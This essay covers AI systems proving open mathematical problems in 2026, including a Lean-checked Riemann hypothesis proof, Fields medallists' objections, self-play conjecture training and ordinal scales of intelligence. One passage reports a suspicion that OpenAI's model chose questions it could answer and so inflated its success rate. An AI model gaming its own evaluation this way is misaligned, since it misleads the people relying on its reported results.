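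He published a Lean proof of 17,374,215 lines in 175,187 files. The communities around Lean and Mathlib, its library of mathematics, used two comparison tools to confirm that the formal statement exactly matched Mathlib's existing definition of the Riemann hypothesis (unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026)).

They also ran several independent proof checkers. Two of these have been formally proved never to accept an incorrect proof, according to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Sutherland repeated the checks, and one of the programs took three and a quarter minutes. He confirmed that the main theorems use only Lean's three standard axioms. These theorems include the generalised Riemann hypothesis for Dirichlet L-functions, which are relatives of the zeta function, but do not cover every function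 to which mathematicians would like to extend the hypothesis.

On 21 November, a day after the announcement, the two communities certified the statement and proof of the original Riemann hypothesis as correct. The 744-state Turing machine that halts only if the hypothesis is false will therefore run forever.

Computers have checked the proof much more thoroughly than people have understood it. Early reports mentioned a written version of more than 250,000 pages, but Alpöge later apologised for a joke about that figure, according to International Business Times Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). James Maynard, a Fields medallist at Oxford, said that no human yet fully understood the proof. In early December the Clay Institute had not decided whether to award the prize, whose rules were written before AI was used in this way.

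The proof may be much simpler than it looked. *Claude AI-led proof may have finally unlocked 167-year-old math riddle* (Datta, 2026) reports that a team of mathematicians reduced it to about 76,000 lines and confirmed that it was correct. That is less than half a percent of the original length, though about eleven times as long as the formal proof that Skelet #17 never halts. If the report is right, mathematicians had missed a proof that was hard to find but not enormously long, and that needed no new axioms.

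### The problems that stayed open

The October model produced no published result for about nine in ten of the problems it received. OpenAI claims that it fully solved about 6%. Leech and colleagues point out that OpenAI had earlier announced a success rate of 45%. Both figures could be accurate, because the rate depends on how hard the chosen problems are, so neither measures what fraction of open problems in mathematics AI systems can solve.

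OpenAI has not revealed which problems the model failed to solve. Sutherland thinks it should. The list could show whether the failures are concentrated in particular fields, and how often the model produced a convincing but false proof. Several mathematicians told Scientific American that some of the questions were too specific, or too contrary to what experts believed, for anyone at OpenAI to have thought of them. They suspected that the model had generated these questions itself, and OpenAI did not respond to this suggestion, Infobae reports. A system that chooses its own questions can raise its success rate by choosing ones it is likely to answer.

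A failed attempt does not show whether a proof is hard to find or too long for anyone to write down, but some problems that AI systems failed to solve this year were solved soon afterward. GPT-5.5 made no progress on Yuen's problem, and a newer model solved it a month later. When Brown discussed the August results, he regretted that they did not include a Millennium problem, and OpenAI announced its Navier-Stokes result the following month. The October release did not prove the Riemann hypothesis, but Alpöge and Claude proved it within six weeks.

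In the last two cases, the later attempt also used far more computing or expert help than the standard three-hour attempt. Many of the other 3,600 or so problems may therefore be solvable with more effort, even without a better model. Nobody knows how many, or how many have no proof that anyone could find.

These successes show that the best human mathematicians had left room for improvement. Experts had worked on several of these problems for decades. Only about a fifth of the October results are counterexamples, which a good search might find, and most of the rest are general proofs. Companies publicise their best results, but there is also broader evidence that AI is useful. Epoch AI's *AI in math* reports that 25% of mathematics preprints in August acknowledged using AI, up from 4% in April, and that 6% credited it with a substantial contribution to the research.

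Part of the advantage seems to come from knowing many fields. Yuen's remark about techniques from two other specialties suggests this, and the number theorist Filippo Nuccio wrote that Alpöge's proof contains basically all the number theory of the last 50 years. This advantage may shrink once AI systems have tried the most promising combinations of existing ideas, though each new theorem adds to the ideas available, and Alpöge and Claude still had to find a substitute for derivatives that worked for whole numbers.

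Expert opinion has been a poor guide to which problems are out of reach. Hindustan Times' *AI may have solved the most important problem in mathematics* reports that Jonathan Keating, an Oxford mathematician, never expected to see even the October result on the zeta function in his lifetime. Some forecasters had expected the Riemann hypothesis to remain unproved until 2035. In October, Terence Tao, a leading mathematician, suggested that people and AI systems together might prove it by 2050, according to Hindustan Times' *The Most Famous Problem in Math Was Just Solved by AI*.

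## Is the supply of worthwhile problems running out?

As AI systems solve more open problems, mathematicians may run short of good ones. Terence Tao raised this possibility in early September 2026, just after OpenAI announced its Navier-Stokes result, writing that fruitful open problems were being "mined in a non-renewable fashion" (quoted in Willison, 2026). He added that even a rumour that someone is working on a problem can now set off a huge AI effort to solve it before the original project has reached its full potential. Mathematicians may respond by keeping promising ideas to themselves, which he said would reverse centuries of open science.

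Unsolved questions are easy to produce, so the worry is about running out of good ones. In 1816 a friend suggested that Carl Friedrich Gauss compete for a prize by proving Fermat's Last Theorem. Gauss replied that the theorem held little interest for him, since he could easily "lay down a multitude of such propositions" that nobody could prove or refute. A fruitful problem has to be within reach of a new idea that is useful elsewhere.

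Whether worthwhile problems run out depends on how many new ones each solution leads to. Suppose that each problem solved by people leads on average to 1.2 new ones worth working on, but each problem solved by an AI system leads to only 0.5, because few people study the solution. The supply then grows if AI systems solve fewer than two in seven problems, and shrinks if they solve more. These numbers are invented, and nobody seems to have measured the real ones. Tao's warning amounts to the claim that the number for AI systems is well below one.

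### The medallists' statement

On 11 September, winners of the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, published a joint statement about what they called a "severe misalignment" between the goals of AI companies and those of mathematics. Howlett's *25 winners of math’s ‘Nobel Prize’ decry the AI invasion* and The Straits Times' *Top maths prize winners warn AI race is threat to field* both count 25 medallists, from Pierre Deligne, who won in 1978, to Yu Deng, who won in 2026. Charter97's *Математики против машин* (2026) describes the 25 as the initial signatories. Howlett also names Naomi Sweeting, an assistant professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, among the first to sign, so the figure of 25 covers only the medallists who signed at the start.

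According to Charter97, the statement came out of a week of discussion among medallists, who shortened the usual rounds of revision because they thought it was urgent. They accept that language models can now solve serious open problems but object to what the solutions are for. An AI company can use a famous problem as a test that its last model failed and its new model passes. The medallists wrote that for mathematicians, solving problems is "only a tool and proxy" for understanding.

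Tao had made a similar argument in a lecture that July. *Mathematics in the age of AI* (Tao, 2026) lists several goals of the profession, including solving problems, building theories and training young mathematicians. In the past, progress on one goal usually brought progress on the others, so it did little harm to count solved problems and assume the rest would follow. Tao thinks AI may break this link, because a system built to solve problems can do so without advancing any of the other goals.

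Some of the harm that mathematicians describe would be serious even if good problems were unlimited. For example, Bumiller reports in *Why one of the world’s greatest mathematicians is on a ‘war footing’* that Tao is concerned young mathematicians may lose years of work when a company solves their problem first.

### How one problem leads to the next

The medallists compare famous problems to landmarks. According to Charter97's summary, these problems matter because working towards a solution usually forces people to find new ideas, methods and even whole fields. Mathematicians then spend months or years analysing the solution in seminars, simplifying it and connecting it to older theories. The medallists fear that mass-produced statements, true or false, could destroy the conditions in which new ideas develop. The survey *From Solvers to Research* (2026) reports a similar warning from the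 mathematician Hugo Duminil-Copin, who thinks that solving conjectures quickly may skip the failed attempts, tool-building and apprenticeship through which fields develop.

The history of Fermat's Last Theorem includes a failed attempt of this kind. In 1847 Gabriel Lamé announced a proof in Paris. He used an enlarged system of whole numbers and assumed that every number in it breaks down into primes in only one way, as ordinary whole numbers do. In some enlarged systems this is false. If one allows numbers of the form a + b√−5, for instance, then

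6 = 2 × 3 = (1 + √−5)(1 − √−5),

and none of the four factors breaks down any further. Ernst Kummer had already found that Lamé's assumption fails too, and had invented "ideal numbers" to restore unique factorisation. With their help he proved Fermat's Last Theorem for every odd prime exponent below 100 except 37, 59 and 67. Richard Dedekind later turned ideal numbers into the modern notion of an ideal, which is now a basic tool of algebra.

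If a machine had given Lamé a finished proof, mathematicians would have had one less reason to look for ideal numbers. But historians think Kummer cared more about extending a law of Gauss's about remainders to higher powers, and he needed ideal numbers for that too. A concept this useful tends to come up in work on several problems, so solving one of them early need not prevent its discovery. The concept is more likely to be missed if AI systems solve all the neighbouring problems at about the same time, as could happen with a release of hundreds of results.

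In the 1970s, William Thurston, a Fields medallist, had an experience closer to what Tao fears, although no machine was involved. His first subject was foliations, which are ways of filling a space with layers, like the pages of a book, and he quickly proved several dramatic theorems about them. In his essay *On Proof and Progress in Mathematics* (1994), he recalls that within a couple of years people began to leave the field, and mathematicians advised one another not to enter it because he was cleaning it out. Thurston believed that many interesting and approachable questions remained.

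Thurston partly blamed the way he had written up his results. His papers relied on background that few readers shared, and he came to think that other mathematicians wanted to understand the subject more than to have a list of answers. When he later worked on three-dimensional spaces, he put much more effort into explaining his methods and left much for others to prove, and that field grew. His two experiences suggest that a very fast solver can drive other mathematicians out of a field well before its problems run out, and that it matters how much the solver explains.

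AI companies have so far explained little about their solutions. Point.md's *Cei mai importanți matematicieni din lume* quotes the medallists' complaint that companies often announce solutions in haste, without taking time to bring out the new methods or credit earlier work. Tao suggests that authors should not publish a result unless they can give a clear, expert-level talk about it. He would treat a proof that no human can explain as incomplete, even if Lean has checked it. A company could still solve a problem under this rule, but it would not get credit until someone had explained the proof, which might lead to new mathematical problems.

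Others want the companies to stop. After OpenAI released 722 manuscripts in October, the new Association for Human Mathematics urged mathematicians to stop working with the company. TechRadar's *Has OpenAI started the 'mathpocalypse'?* reports that the advisory group OpenAI claimed legitimacy from had advised AI companies not to test advanced problems on internal models.

### Solved problems that open new ones

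Solving a problem raises further questions. After OpenAI's model refuted Erdős's conjecture about how many pairs among n points in the plane can be at distance one, mathematicians could ask what the maximum is. Joel Spencer, Endre Szemerédi and William Trotter proved in 1984 that it cannot exceed a fixed multiple of n^(4/3). The true answer lies between that limit and what the model's arrangements achieve, and few people would have thought to look there while they believed the conjecture.

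But AI systems can work on the follow-up questions too. Within about ten weeks of OpenAI's Navier-Stokes result, Alpöge and Buckmaster claimed to have settled the case it left open. Questions that appear directly after a result, such as whether it holds under weaker conditions or with a better constant, are the easiest to state and give to a machine. The kind of question that Kummer's work produced took people decades to recognise.

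A second reply is that understanding can come after a proof. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) argues that mathematicians look for significant truths and the connections between them, and that proofs confirm what they find but are not the main purpose of mathematics. A mathematician who knows that a statement is true can still ask why. A team reportedly simplified the formal proof of the Riemann hypothesis soon after it appeared, which is some evidence that people will do this.

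The Riemann hypothesis attracts more attention than almost any other problem, though, and several hundred lesser results are unlikely to each receive the same effort. Tao divides the work on a problem into five stages: finding a proof, verifying it, explaining it, having other mathematicians absorb it, and giving it a place in the standard theory. AI greatly speeds up the first two. The last two depend on experts who mostly volunteer their time, so he expects a backlog of proofs. *Navigating the AI crisis* (2026) puts AI's present contribution to collective understanding at "near absolute zero", which is hard to reconcile with Yuen's account of what he learned from the proof about quantum games. Collas (2026), in *Fundamental Mathematics in the Age of AI*, thinks the trouble started before AI. He calls theorems the residue of mathematical work and holds that the profession had already begun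 to mistake them for its product.

Noam Brown of OpenAI said in the summer of 2026 that the models were not yet building new branches of mathematics. This may reassure mathematicians who want there to be work left for them. But it also supports Tao's warning, because a system that solves problems without building theories uses up the supply of problems and adds little to it.

There is little evidence that this has changed since. *Calabi-Yau at 50* (November 2026) still treats it as an open question whether AI can create new problems, conjectures and fields. Its author reports that some colleagues think this impossible, but keeps an open mind because solving an open problem already takes creativity, and such steps might add up to creating a field. The substitute for derivatives in the proof of the Riemann hypothesis is the sort of idea that might start a theory, but Alpöge says he found it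 himself. If OpenAI's model invented some of the questions in the October release, as several mathematicians suspected, that would show only that it can state questions it can answer.

The existing supply has not run out. In June 2026, mathematicians met in London and five other cities to choose 50 hard and important problems for Epoch AI, all with solutions that a computer could check. One is to find three whole numbers, possibly negative, whose cubes add up to 114. Bigganchinta, a Bengali science magazine, reports that some of the problems had been solved by late September but most were still open.

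Problems can also lose their worth before anyone solves them. In 1978 Rob Kirby published 80 open problems about deformable shapes, which guided research in that field for decades. He published a second list in 1997, and in October 2023 several dozen mathematicians met to write a third. Quanta Magazine's *A New Agenda for Low-Dimensional Topology* (2024) reports that most of the old problems were still unsolved, but many had gone out of fashion. Maggie Miller, one of the 14 editors, wanted problems whose solution could change the field. Fields have thus had to renew their lists, and the people who did so had spent years working on the existing problems.

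### 2,616 solutions in four days

The number of solved problems can mean little, as the website Left to Solve shows. An 18-year-old engineering student in France built the site over three nights, and it opened on 26 November 2026. It lists tens of thousands of open problems. Anyone with a subscription to an AI coding agent can connect the agent, which picks a problem and submits a proof for Lean to check. Tom's Guide's *AI agents reportedly solved more than 2,600 math problems* reports that the site counted 2,616 problems as solved on the following Monday.

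That is about 27 an hour. At that rate, agents would get through a list as long as Kirby's first one in three hours, but the two kinds of problem are hardly comparable. Many of the site's problems come from the On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences (OEIS), a catalogue of several hundred thousand lists of whole numbers to which anyone can propose additions. Contributors often add a remark about a pattern they have noticed but cannot prove. Such a remark is literally an open problem, even if no one has ever spent much time on it.

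One entry in the catalogue lists the powers of 2 whose digits are all even: 2, 4, 8, 64 and 2,048. There seem to be no more, since a long number is very likely to contain an odd digit, but no proof is known. Gauss said of Fermat's problem that anyone could fill a page with similar questions, and the same is true here. For example, one can ask which powers of 2 contain no zero, the largest known being 2⁸⁶, or ask about the digits of powers of 3 instead.

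Some problems that look arbitrary are worthwhile, so a problem's worth can't be judged from its wording. For example, Erdős asked which powers of 2 can be written in base 3 without the digit 2. The only known ones are 1, 4 and 256, and his question has led to serious research on how powers behave in different bases.

The site's total also includes solutions that were already known, solutions that await review, and valid proofs about badly translated statements. If the translator forgets to exclude the number 1, for example, an agent may refute a conjecture in a single line. Left to Solve puts these cases into separate categories, and Tom's Guide warns readers not to treat the total as 2,616 major discoveries.

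The same caution applies to better-known collections, such as the Erdős problems. The Decoder's *Terence Tao says GPT-5.2 Pro cracked an Erdos problem* reports Tao's warning that these problems differ in difficulty by "several orders of magnitude", and that many of the easier ones had never received serious study. Mathematics may therefore lose very little when many open problems are solved, though it could lose a great deal from a single solution if a field's research was organized around that problem.

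### How AM ran dry

If machines use up good problems, perhaps they can also supply new ones. In 1976 Douglas Lenat, then a doctoral student at Stanford, described a program called AM (Automated Mathematician) that seemed to do this. It started with about a hundred simple concepts, such as sets, lists and equality, and followed some 250 rules of thumb to look for new concepts and patterns, but it didn't prove anything.

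AM kept a list of possible tasks, each with a score for how promising it looked, and always worked on the one with the highest score. A task might be to find examples of a concept. If AM found very few, one rule had it propose making the concept more general, and if it found too many, another had it propose narrowing the concept. A new concept received its own score, based partly on the scores of the concepts it came from, and led to further tasks.

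In this way AM arrived at whole numbers, addition and multiplication. It then looked at how many divisors numbers have. Following a rule to examine extreme cases, it reached the numbers with exactly two divisors, which are the primes. AM then conjectured that every number breaks down into primes in only one way, and also arrived at Goldbach's conjecture.

After that, Lenat's program kept producing concepts, but fewer and fewer of them were interesting. Lenat first thought this was because its rules of thumb suited sets better than numbers, and that a program would need to invent new rules as it moved into new areas. He built a second program, Eurisko, to do this.

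In *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work* (1984), Lenat and John Seely Brown gave a deeper explanation. AM stored each concept as a short program in the language Lisp, and made new concepts by changing these programs slightly. Its definition of equality for lists had two conditions:

1. The first items are equal.
2. The remaining lists are equal, by this same definition.

Without the first condition, the program no longer compares items. It removes them from both lists one at a time and checks that the lists run out together. Two lists now count as equal whenever they have the same length, which leads almost directly to the idea of number.

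Lenat and Brown concluded that AM succeeded because Lisp suits elementary mathematics so well that small changes to a short definition often give another meaningful one, whereas a random change to a program usually produces nonsense. Much of AM's apparent creativity came from the language. As its concepts moved further from the starting point, their Lisp definitions grew longer, and a smaller share of the possible changes made sense. AM could have kept generating definitions forever, but it lacked a way to find the good ones.

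Even AM's early successes call for some caution, because Lenat watched the program run, could give names to concepts he recognised, and knew which results to report. In 1984 the computer scientists Graeme Ritchie and Keith Hanna pointed out that the published descriptions of AM did not fully match how it worked, so it is hard to tell how much it achieved by general rules.

### Questions from machines that people took up

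Later programs produced questions that mathematicians did find worth answering. In the 1980s Siemion Fajtlowicz wrote Graffiti, which compared numerical properties across a stored collection of networks and generated conjectures from inequalities that held for all of them. One conjecture was that in any connected network, the average distance between two points is at most the size of the largest set of points with no links between them. For three points linked in a row, the distances are 1, 1 and 2, so the average is 4/3, and the largest unlinked set consists of the 2 end points. Fan Chung proved the conjecture in 1988.

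Simon Colton's program HR, named after the mathematicians Hardy and Ramanujan, invented number sequences in the 1990s. One consists of the numbers that are divisible by their number of divisors: 1, 2, 8, 9, 12, 18, 24 and so on. The number 9 is included because it has three divisors and is divisible by 3. The odd members are all perfect squares, because only squares have an odd number of divisors. Colton submitted the sequence to the OEIS, which accepted it, and later learned that two mathematicians had already defined it in 1990. The OEIS catalogue, from which AI agents now take problems, therefore already contained some generated by a program.

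A better example of a machine helping to open a subject came in 2022, from Yang-Hui He, Kyu-Hwan Lee, Thomas Oliver and Alexey Pozdnyakov. They had trained programs to guess the rank of an elliptic curve from the number of solutions its equation has when numbers are treated as equal if they leave the same remainder on division by a prime. The programs were surprisingly accurate. To find out why, Pozdnyakov took thousands of curves of the same rank and plotted the average number of solutions for each prime. The points formed waves, which the team called murmurations, after the shapes made by flocks of starlings. Number theorists had studied these counts for decades without noticing the waves. Nina Zubrilina proved a formula for a closely related case the following year, and others have since extended the work.

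In all these cases, people decided which of the machine's outputs deserved attention. Murmurations, for example, were discovered because someone wondered why a program had succeeded.

### Training on self-made conjectures

AlphaProof practised mainly on translations of existing problems, with machine-written variants added for the hardest ones. Other systems write their own conjectures throughout their training, mainly to get more practice. Poesia, Broman and colleagues (2024) describe one in *Learning Formal Mathematics From Intrinsic Motivation*. Their system, Minimo, starts with nothing but the axioms of a subject and a language model that has not learned anything yet. It repeats the following cycle:

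1. The model writes conjectures one symbol at a time. A filter offers it only symbols that can still lead to a meaningful statement, so even an untrained model writes valid ones.
2. The same model guides a search for a proof of each conjecture.
3. For every proof it finds, the system calculates how likely the model was to choose those steps. If it gave each of four steps a chance of one half, the proof had a chance of 1 in 16. If it gave each a chance of one tenth, the proof had a chance of 1 in 10,000, and the conjecture counts as hard.
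4. The model trains on the proofs and on the difficulty of the conjectures. In the next round, the system asks it for hard ones.

A failed search is still useful because it usually proves other facts along the way. The system also trains on these facts as if they had been its goals.

Poesia and colleagues tested Minimo on propositional logic, arithmetic and group theory. In all three, its conjectures became harder over successive rounds, as judged by the original model, and its later versions were better at proving them. It also got better at proving theorems written by people. These were elementary exercises, but Minimo had trained without any human examples.

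Dong and Ma (2025) applied the idea on a much larger scale in *STP* (self-play theorem prover). They wanted to solve a problem with ordinary training, in which a system repeatedly attempts a fixed set of statements and learns from its successes. The system soon proves the easy statements, and if it succeeds only once in 100,000 attempts on the rest, nearly all further computing is wasted.

In STP, one language model plays two roles. As the conjecturer, it reads a known theorem with its proof and writes a related statement. As the prover, it attempts each new statement many times, and Lean checks the results. The prover then trains on its correct proofs, while the conjecturer trains on the statements that the prover proved in only a few of its attempts. The conjecturer therefore learns to write statements just within the prover's ability, and these become harder as the prover improves. Dong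 and Ma also discard conjectures that are long relative to their proofs, since a model can easily make a statement look difficult by adding clutter.

The trained system proved 28.5% of the statements in LeanWorkbook, a large collection of mostly contest-style problems, compared with the previous best of 13.2% from ordinary training. The system solved only 8 of 644 problems from the Putnam competition for university students, far below what AI systems could do a year later. The comparison with ordinary training matters more here than the final score because it shows that a system can make better use of its computing by setting its own exercises.

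The exercises have served their purpose once the prover has learned from them. The training does not reward conjectures for being useful to anyone else, and Dong and Ma do not claim that STP's conjectures advance mathematics. A conjecturer can supply a prover with statements of the right difficulty indefinitely, which would solve the shortage of practice material but not the shortage that Tao describes.

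Tsoukalas and colleagues (2025) return to Lenat's question in *Learning Interestingness in Automated Mathematical Theory Formation*. Their system can define new concepts as well as state and prove conjectures. A language model writes small programs that score how interesting a concept is, and the system keeps and modifies those that lead to the best discoveries. The resulting programs were better than hand-written ones at leading the system to known concepts in elementary number theory and finite fields (number systems with finitely many elements). Rediscovery is a sensible test because people already agree that concepts such as primes are worth defining. But it measures agreement with mathematicians' past choices, so a scoring program that passes may still be useless in unexplored areas of mathematics.

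### Can a program measure interest?

STP uses difficulty as its measure, and Graffiti used a different one. In later versions, it kept a new inequality only if, for at least one stored network, the inequality gave a sharper limit than all those it already had. This prevents endless weaker versions of the same statement. Each measure also gives high scores to some statements that few people would care about:

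| Measure | A dull statement that scores well |
|---|---|
| Difficulty for the current prover | A certain large number has exactly two prime factors, both large |
| Sharper than all earlier inequalities in some case | An inequality that helps with one peculiar network |
| Similarity to what mathematicians have valued | A slight variation on a famous theorem |

A more ambitious proposal is to measure how much a theorem shortens other proofs. In *Machine Learning and Information Theory Concepts towards an AI Mathematician* (2024), Yoshua Bengio and Nikolay Malkin suggest that a good body of theorems is like a good summary. It should be short, and as many provable statements as possible should be derivable from it in a few steps. For example, a lemma that takes 200 lines to prove and saves 30 lines in each of 50 other proofs saves 1,300 lines overall. A theorem saves nothing if no other proof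 uses it, even if it was hard to prove.

This comes much closer to what mathematicians value. The lemma that f(x, y) stays within every inductive collection would score well in Boolos's example, since it reduces an impossibly long proof to a page. But the score depends on which other statements count. If every provable statement counts, padded ones such as "A and A and A" could dominate the score, and a lemma about padding would look important. If only published theorems count, the score again depends on mathematicians' past choices.

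Fermat's Last Theorem would also rank low, because few other results follow from it. The theorem Wiles proved to reach it, which links elliptic curves to a family of highly symmetric functions, would rank high, because number theorists use it all the time. That ranking may be right for theorems, but it misses the value of Fermat's question as a problem, which gave people a reason to build number theory for 350 years. Gauss could not have worked this out by any calculation in 1816.

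An open problem is valuable largely for what people discover while working on it, so comparing finished proofs comes too late to help choose problems. Training also needs a score within hours or days, but Tao says a result finds its lasting place only when mathematicians restate it in its natural form and teach it to the next generation. He considers this stage the slowest and the one AI tools can speed up least. A system that sets its own problems would therefore have to learn from quicker measures, such as difficulty or shorter proofs, and people would learn only years later whether its problems were good.

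## Does endless mathematics mean that intelligence has no upper limit?

The argument from endless mathematics to unlimited intelligence has five premises:

1. There are always harder problems.
2. A more capable reasoner solves more of them.
3. Ability lies on a single scale.
4. Someone can build reasoners at the higher levels of that scale.
5. Solving more problems is worth something.

Mathematics does contain ever harder problems. However much time and paper a reasoner has, some theorems need longer proofs than it could write.

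The premise that a more capable reasoner solves more problems is almost true by definition. If "more capable" just means "solves more problems", one extra stored answer makes a reasoner more capable. If it means something like "better at finding ideas", the premise is a prediction. It held in 2026, when new models solved problems on which older ones had made no progress, but no theorem guarantees that it always will. The other three premises are more doubtful.

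### Three reasoners that beat one another in a circle

Suppose three reasoners take exams in three subjects, with these marks out of ten:

| Reasoner | Combinatorics | Geometry | Analysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 6 | 3 |
| B | 3 | 9 | 6 |
| C | 6 | 3 | 9 |

B does better than A in two of the three subjects, C does better than B in two, and A does better than C in two, so there is no natural way to rank them. The Marquis de Condorcet found the same problem in eighteenth-century voting theory, where one majority can prefer A to B, another B to C, and a third C to A.

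*Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) uses this connection with elections. It compares agents that act in an environment and receive rewards, and each environment in effect votes for the agent that does better in it. An ultrafilter is a consistent way of deciding which sets of environments count as a majority, so the resulting ranking never goes in a circle. But there are many ultrafilters, and two of them can rank the same pair of agents in opposite orders, so getting a single scale requires choosing one ultrafilter.

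Real systems have uneven abilities too, as the First Proof results in June showed.

Ability in mathematics may also fail to carry over to other subjects. In *Brief remark on OpenAI’s giant math drop*, Marcus (2026) wrote that the system behind the October results might be a step towards general intelligence, or it might be a clever use of Lean and machine-made training data, "with no generality whatsoever". He thought OpenAI had revealed too little for anyone to tell which. If the second possibility is correct, AI systems could keep improving at mathematics, where a program can check their work, but level off in subjects where their work can't be checked.

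### Naming larger ordinals

Some researchers have designed scales of intelligence with no upper limit. The idea goes back to the British statistician I. J. Good, who in 1965 predicted an "intelligence explosion" in which machines would design ever better machines.

In *Human and Machine Logic* (2003, first published in 1967), Good answers Lucas's claim that minds are not machines. He imagines a game in which a person keeps adding true statements that a theorem-proving program has missed. He calls the person's victory hollow, because a second program could do the same. The game then becomes a contest in counting through the ordinals, since each player tries to continue the process longer than the other. Good believed that a well-written program could count as far as any person. In 1969, he returned to the contest of naming larger ordinals.

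*Measuring the intelligence of an idealized mechanical knowing agent* (Alexander, 2019) turns a similar contest into a measure of intelligence. The measure uses programs that print other programs. A program is a genuine notation if everything it prints is a genuine notation, and it then stands for the smallest ordinal greater than those of all the programs it prints. A program that prints nothing is therefore a genuine notation, and it stands for 0.

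| Program | What it prints | Ordinal |
|---|---|---|
| P₀ | nothing | 0 |
| P₁ | P₀ | 1 |
| P₂ | P₁ | 2 |
| P_ω | P₀, P₁, P₂ and so on forever | ω |
| P_ω+1 | P_ω | ω + 1 |

An agent's level is the smallest ordinal greater than every ordinal for which it knows a genuine notation. Alexander's agents are highly idealised. They only list truths, forever and without error, and a program could produce each agent's list.

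Suppose one such agent, A, knows only that P₀, P₁, P₂ and all the later finite ones are genuine. The smallest ordinal above 0, 1, 2, … is ω, so A is at level ω. Agent B knows this too, and has also noticed that P_ω prints only genuine notations, which makes P_ω genuine and puts B at level ω + 1. If B then realises that printing a genuine notation always gives another one, it can add P_(ω+1), P_(ω+2) and so on, and rise to level ω·2.

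Alexander conjectures that each new leap of this kind takes strictly more intelligence than the last. There is no highest level, because for any agent there could be another that also knows a notation for a larger ordinal.

On Alexander's scale, some levels may stay out of reach even if improvement never ends. Agents at levels 1, 2, 3, … improve forever without reaching ω. He imagines a master agent that spends eternity designing better and better agents while keeping them all below itself. If scores were ordinary numbers and each new agent beat the last by at least a point, the agents would eventually overtake any given agent.

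### A guessing game

Alexander mentions that naming large ordinals is closely related to naming fast-growing functions. One sequence of such functions begins with n + 1, and each later function applies the previous one n times, starting from n. This gives 2n, then n × 2ⁿ, and so on. For n = 3, the first three functions give 4, 6 and 24, and the fourth gives a number with more than 121 million digits, almost exactly the number of steps in Goodstein's sequence from 4. The function for ω comes after all the numbered functions and applies the nth function to n.

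In 2011 Bill Hibbard proposed measuring intelligence with a hierarchy of ever harder environments. In one version, an agent repeatedly guesses whether its opponent will play 0 or 1, while the opponent tries to be unpredictable. The agent beats the opponent if, from some round on, every guess is right. Hibbard grouped opponents by how much computing time they may use. An agent's score is the highest group for which it beats every opponent in that group and all lower ones. No program can beat all opponents, because for any program there is an opponent that runs the same program to find its next guess and plays the opposite.

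Alexander and Hibbard argued in 2021 that this proposal contained two separate ideas. One is to measure an agent by how fast the running times of the opponents it beats can grow. The other is Hibbard's particular list of growth rates. They considered the list somewhat arbitrary and examined several alternatives. Some ways of comparing growth do not rank every pair of functions. For example, one function may be far larger than another at even numbers but far smaller at odd numbers.

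Another weakness of the game as a test of intelligence is that a simple method does well at it. The method sets any computable time limit and lists all the opponents that keep to it. In each round, it finds the first opponent on the list that fits all the moves so far and predicts that opponent's next move. Each wrong guess eliminates at least one opponent. If the real opponent is on the list, it is never eliminated, so the wrong guesses must eventually stop. With a longer time limit, the same method reaches a higher group. The score therefore depends mostly on how much time the agent has.

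### Who judges the contest?

Ordinals can be hard to compare. For example, a program could check the even numbers from 4 upwards for a counterexample to Goldbach's conjecture. It prints P₀ after the first number, P₁ after the second and so on, but stops if it finds a counterexample. If the conjecture is true, this program stands for ω and ties with P_ω. If it is false, the program stands for some finite ordinal and loses. A judge would have to settle the conjecture to announce the result.

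No program can judge every such contest. Similarly, *Naming the largest number* (2018) points out that in a contest to name the largest whole number, no algorithm can determine whether an entry is valid if the players may use the full language of number theory.

A more serious objection is that an agent can get a high score without any talent. Alexander notes that his agents don't need to know what ordinals are. He gives the example of an agent that accepts a notation for ε₀ because it trusts its mathematics professor, who said that ε₀ is an ordinal. This agent is at level ε₀ + 1 or above. An agent that has worked out notations for all the smaller ordinals by itself, but has never come across ε₀, is only at level ε₀.

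Alexander's measure also ignores time, so even the best reasoner that keeps to ZFC could score no higher than a program that searches through all the proofs in ZFC. Proving the Riemann hypothesis would not change an agent's level if its axioms already implied the result, because the agent would have found the proof given unlimited time. The scale measures what an agent accepts, but the speed-up theorems show how much of a better reasoner's advantage comes from shorter proofs.

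### A score with a maximum

A better-known measure has a top. In *A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence*, Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter score an agent by its rewards in all the environments that a program can produce. The score is the sum, over these environments, of

2⁻ᴷ × V,

where V is the agent's average total reward in the environment, between 0 and 1, and K is the environment's complexity, meaning the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it. An environment with a 10-bit program counts for 1/1,024, and one with a 20-bit program for about a millionth. In a suitable programming language all these weights add up to at most 1, so no agent can score more than that.

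An ideal agent called AIXI gets the highest possible score. No program can carry out AIXI exactly, so every computable agent scores below the maximum, but computable agents can get arbitrarily close to it. For example, a program could store a table of AIXI's first million or billion moves in every possible situation, although nobody could work out what to put in the table. So this scale has no best computable agent either.

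A simplified example shows how the two kinds of scale are related. In an endless series of mathematics exams, each harder than the last, every agent passes all the exams up to some point and fails the rest. Legg and Hutter's method might give the exams weights of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. Another method might count the exams an agent passes.

| Exams passed | Weighted score | Simple count |
|---|---|---|
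| 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 2 |
| 10 | 0.9990 | 10 |
| 20 | 0.999999 | 20 |

The exams, the agents and their order are the same in both columns. An agent that passes the twenty-first exam gains a full point on one scale and about half a millionth on the other. The mathematics does not determine how much a harder problem should count, so it does not determine which scale is right. Hibbard objected to Legg and Hutter's measure because it gives easy environments more weight than hard ones. Someone who cares mainly about everyday tasks might think that weighting is right.

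### Can a reasoner build its superior?

An endless scale matters little if nobody can build reasoners high up on it. Alexander uses his measure to argue that this may be impossible in one important case. Suppose a designer S creates an agent T, knows T's program and knows that everything T asserts is true. His argument then takes three steps:

1. From T's program, S can write a program that prints every notation T will ever recognise.
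2. S knows that T asserts only truths, so S knows that all of these notations are genuine.
3. The program that prints them is therefore also a genuine notation, and it stands for an ordinal above all those that T recognises.

S is therefore at a higher level than T. Every decreasing sequence of ordinals is finite, so a chain in which each agent designs and fully trusts the next must also end. Alexander concludes that an intelligence explosion is at least not inevitable.

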